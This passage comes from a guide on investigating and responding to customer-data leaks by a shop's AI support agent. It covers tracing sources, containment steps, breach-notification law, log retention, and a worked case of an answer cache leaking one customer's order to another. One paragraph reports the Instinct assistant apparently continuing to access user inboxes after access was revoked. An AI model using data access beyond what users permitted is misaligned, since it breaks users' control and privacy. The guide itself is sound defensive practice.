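4. Check the session logs to see who was signed in, whether the reply belonged to that session, and whether the customer had pasted the text in earlier.

A match in the records has to be specific to suggest a leak. An invented surname will often match some real customer's, but a full name, street address and product together are unlikely to match by accident.

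| Does the text match another customer's record? | Was it in the context? | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | A leak, unless the customer supplied the text or may see the record |
| Yes | No | A reply from a cache or another session, a fine-tuned model's memory, incomplete logs or coincidence |
| No | Yes | False text in a tool result, note or web page, or a record that has since changed |
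| No | No | Probably an invention |

The harness can make this tracing much faster by recording the source and owner of each piece of text it adds to the context. If a private record in the context belongs to someone other than the signed-in customer, the shop has found the fault without interpreting the reply.

Dates can also help distinguish live access from searches of stored copies. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes Instinct as still accessing inboxes after users had revoked its access. In the AI Incident Database's narrower account, the newest email Instinct had stored reportedly dated from before Vo disconnected it, which suggests that the assistant was searching old copies. A summary of an email that arrived after the disconnection would have been much better evidence of live access.

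An agent's explanation of a reported leak may be worth keeping as part of the record, but it isn't evidence of the cause. The agent can see only its current context, which may no longer contain the text in question, and it can't see the caches and queues around it. It might apologise for mixing up two accounts when it had invented everything, or for inventing an address that was real.

If a customer might act on an invented balance, the shop should still apply the controls for false answers and tell the customer that the figure was wrong.

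### Responding to a confirmed leak

Jungco (2026), in *Public AI App Data Exposure*, which concerns company data that staff have shared with public AI apps, advises verifying the exposure, preserving evidence, containing the risk and assessing notification duties. A hosted agent's operator can usually stop the leak before preserving anything, because switching off a tool destroys no evidence. For the shop, a sensible order is:

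1. Switch off the tool or store that leaked, or the whole agent if the source is unclear.
2. Copy the relevant logs, records and settings to a place that few people can open, and suspend automatic deletion.
3. Revoke any tokens that may have leaked, and replace longer-lived keys.
4. Remove the leaked text from memories, caches and saved conversations.
5. Search for other customers affected by the same fault.
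6. Notify regulators and customers as the law requires.

Emptying a cache before copying it could destroy the only record of whose data leaked. Saved conversations are easy to miss in step 4. If a stranger's address stays in a customer's history, the harness will put it back into the context with the next message.

Notification law depends on where the affected people live and what leaked. Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Article 34 requires the company to tell the affected people without undue delay if the risk to them is high. A supplier that runs an agent for other businesses must notify those businesses without undue delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a 96-hour deadline and a higher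 threshold for notifying authorities, so an operator should check which rules are in force.

Every US state has its own breach notification law. California's SB 446, for example, set a 30-day deadline for telling affected residents, starting in 2026. Many state laws cover a name only when it is combined with something like a Social Security number or bank details, so a leaked delivery address may not trigger them. The shop should have a lawyer work out which laws apply before anything goes wrong, because a 72-hour deadline leaves little time to do it afterward.

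The logs needed for an investigation are also a target. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that Cybernews found 17.6 million exposed files in a storage bucket belonging to the AI service 302.ai. The files included more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information, though nobody has confirmed malicious access.

If an operator keeps full contexts forever, they become a second copy of its customer database, probably with weaker checks. The shop could keep the full text for 30 days, encrypted and with credentials removed, and let only a few named employees read it. After that, it could keep only the source and owner of each piece of text. Those entries still reveal something about customers, but they contain no addresses or messages, and the shop can use them to find who was affected by a fault discovered months later.

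### A reported leak at the shop

Suppose a customer writes to the shop at 14:10 on a Tuesday and attaches a screenshot. She had asked the agent, "Where is my parcel?" and it told her that a blue kettle was on its way to 22 Alder Court. She hasn't ordered a kettle and doesn't live there.

An employee searches the orders and finds a blue kettle going to 22 Alder Court for another customer. This makes an invention very unlikely, but `get_order` has an ownership check and a row-level rule behind it, and its log shows no call from the first customer's session. The employee then finds the log entry for the reply:

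```
response: 88214
signed-in account: 17
model called: no
source: answer cache, entry 3051
entry created by account: 29406
```

The harness sent this reply without calling the model, reusing an answer the model had written for the kettle's owner on Monday. If the employee had asked the agent about the reply, the agent would have found no kettle in customer 17's orders and might well have apologised for making one up.

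By 14:35 the shop has confirmed the leak and switched off the answer cache. The agent can stay on, since every other data store has passed its checks. The employee copies the cache and the logs before emptying the cache. The cached answers contained no credentials, so there are no tokens to revoke.

A developer finds the cause in a release from Monday morning. The release made the harness add each customer's latest order to the context at the start of a conversation, to save a tool call. The harness loaded the right order for the right customer, so every permission check passed. But the cache's code rejected only answers whose context contained saved notes or a `get_order` result. The preloaded order was neither, so the code treated the answer as safe for everyone.

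The shop searches its logs for cached answers that drew on a customer's order. It finds nine, which the harness had shown 31 times to 28 other customers. It deletes those replies from the 28 customers' saved conversations. That afternoon, it also starts telling each of the nine people whose details leaked exactly what other customers saw, because any of them may be hiding from a former partner without the shop knowing.

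Two of the nine live in the EU. The shop counts its 72 hours from 14:35 on Tuesday, when it confirmed the leak, so it has until 14:35 on Friday to notify the authority if the breach meets the threshold. It doesn't wait for the final count, because the regulation lets a company supply details in stages.

The repair replaces the cache's list of forbidden sources with a list of sources an answer may draw on. Any new source stays out of the cache until a programmer adds it to that list.

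The shop skipped the conversation tests on Monday because no tool, prompt or model had changed. A full rerun would have caught the fault only if A and B asked the same question, so the developer adds a test in which they do, with a canary in B's latest order. The shop switches the cache back on only after this test fails on Monday's release and passes on the repaired one.
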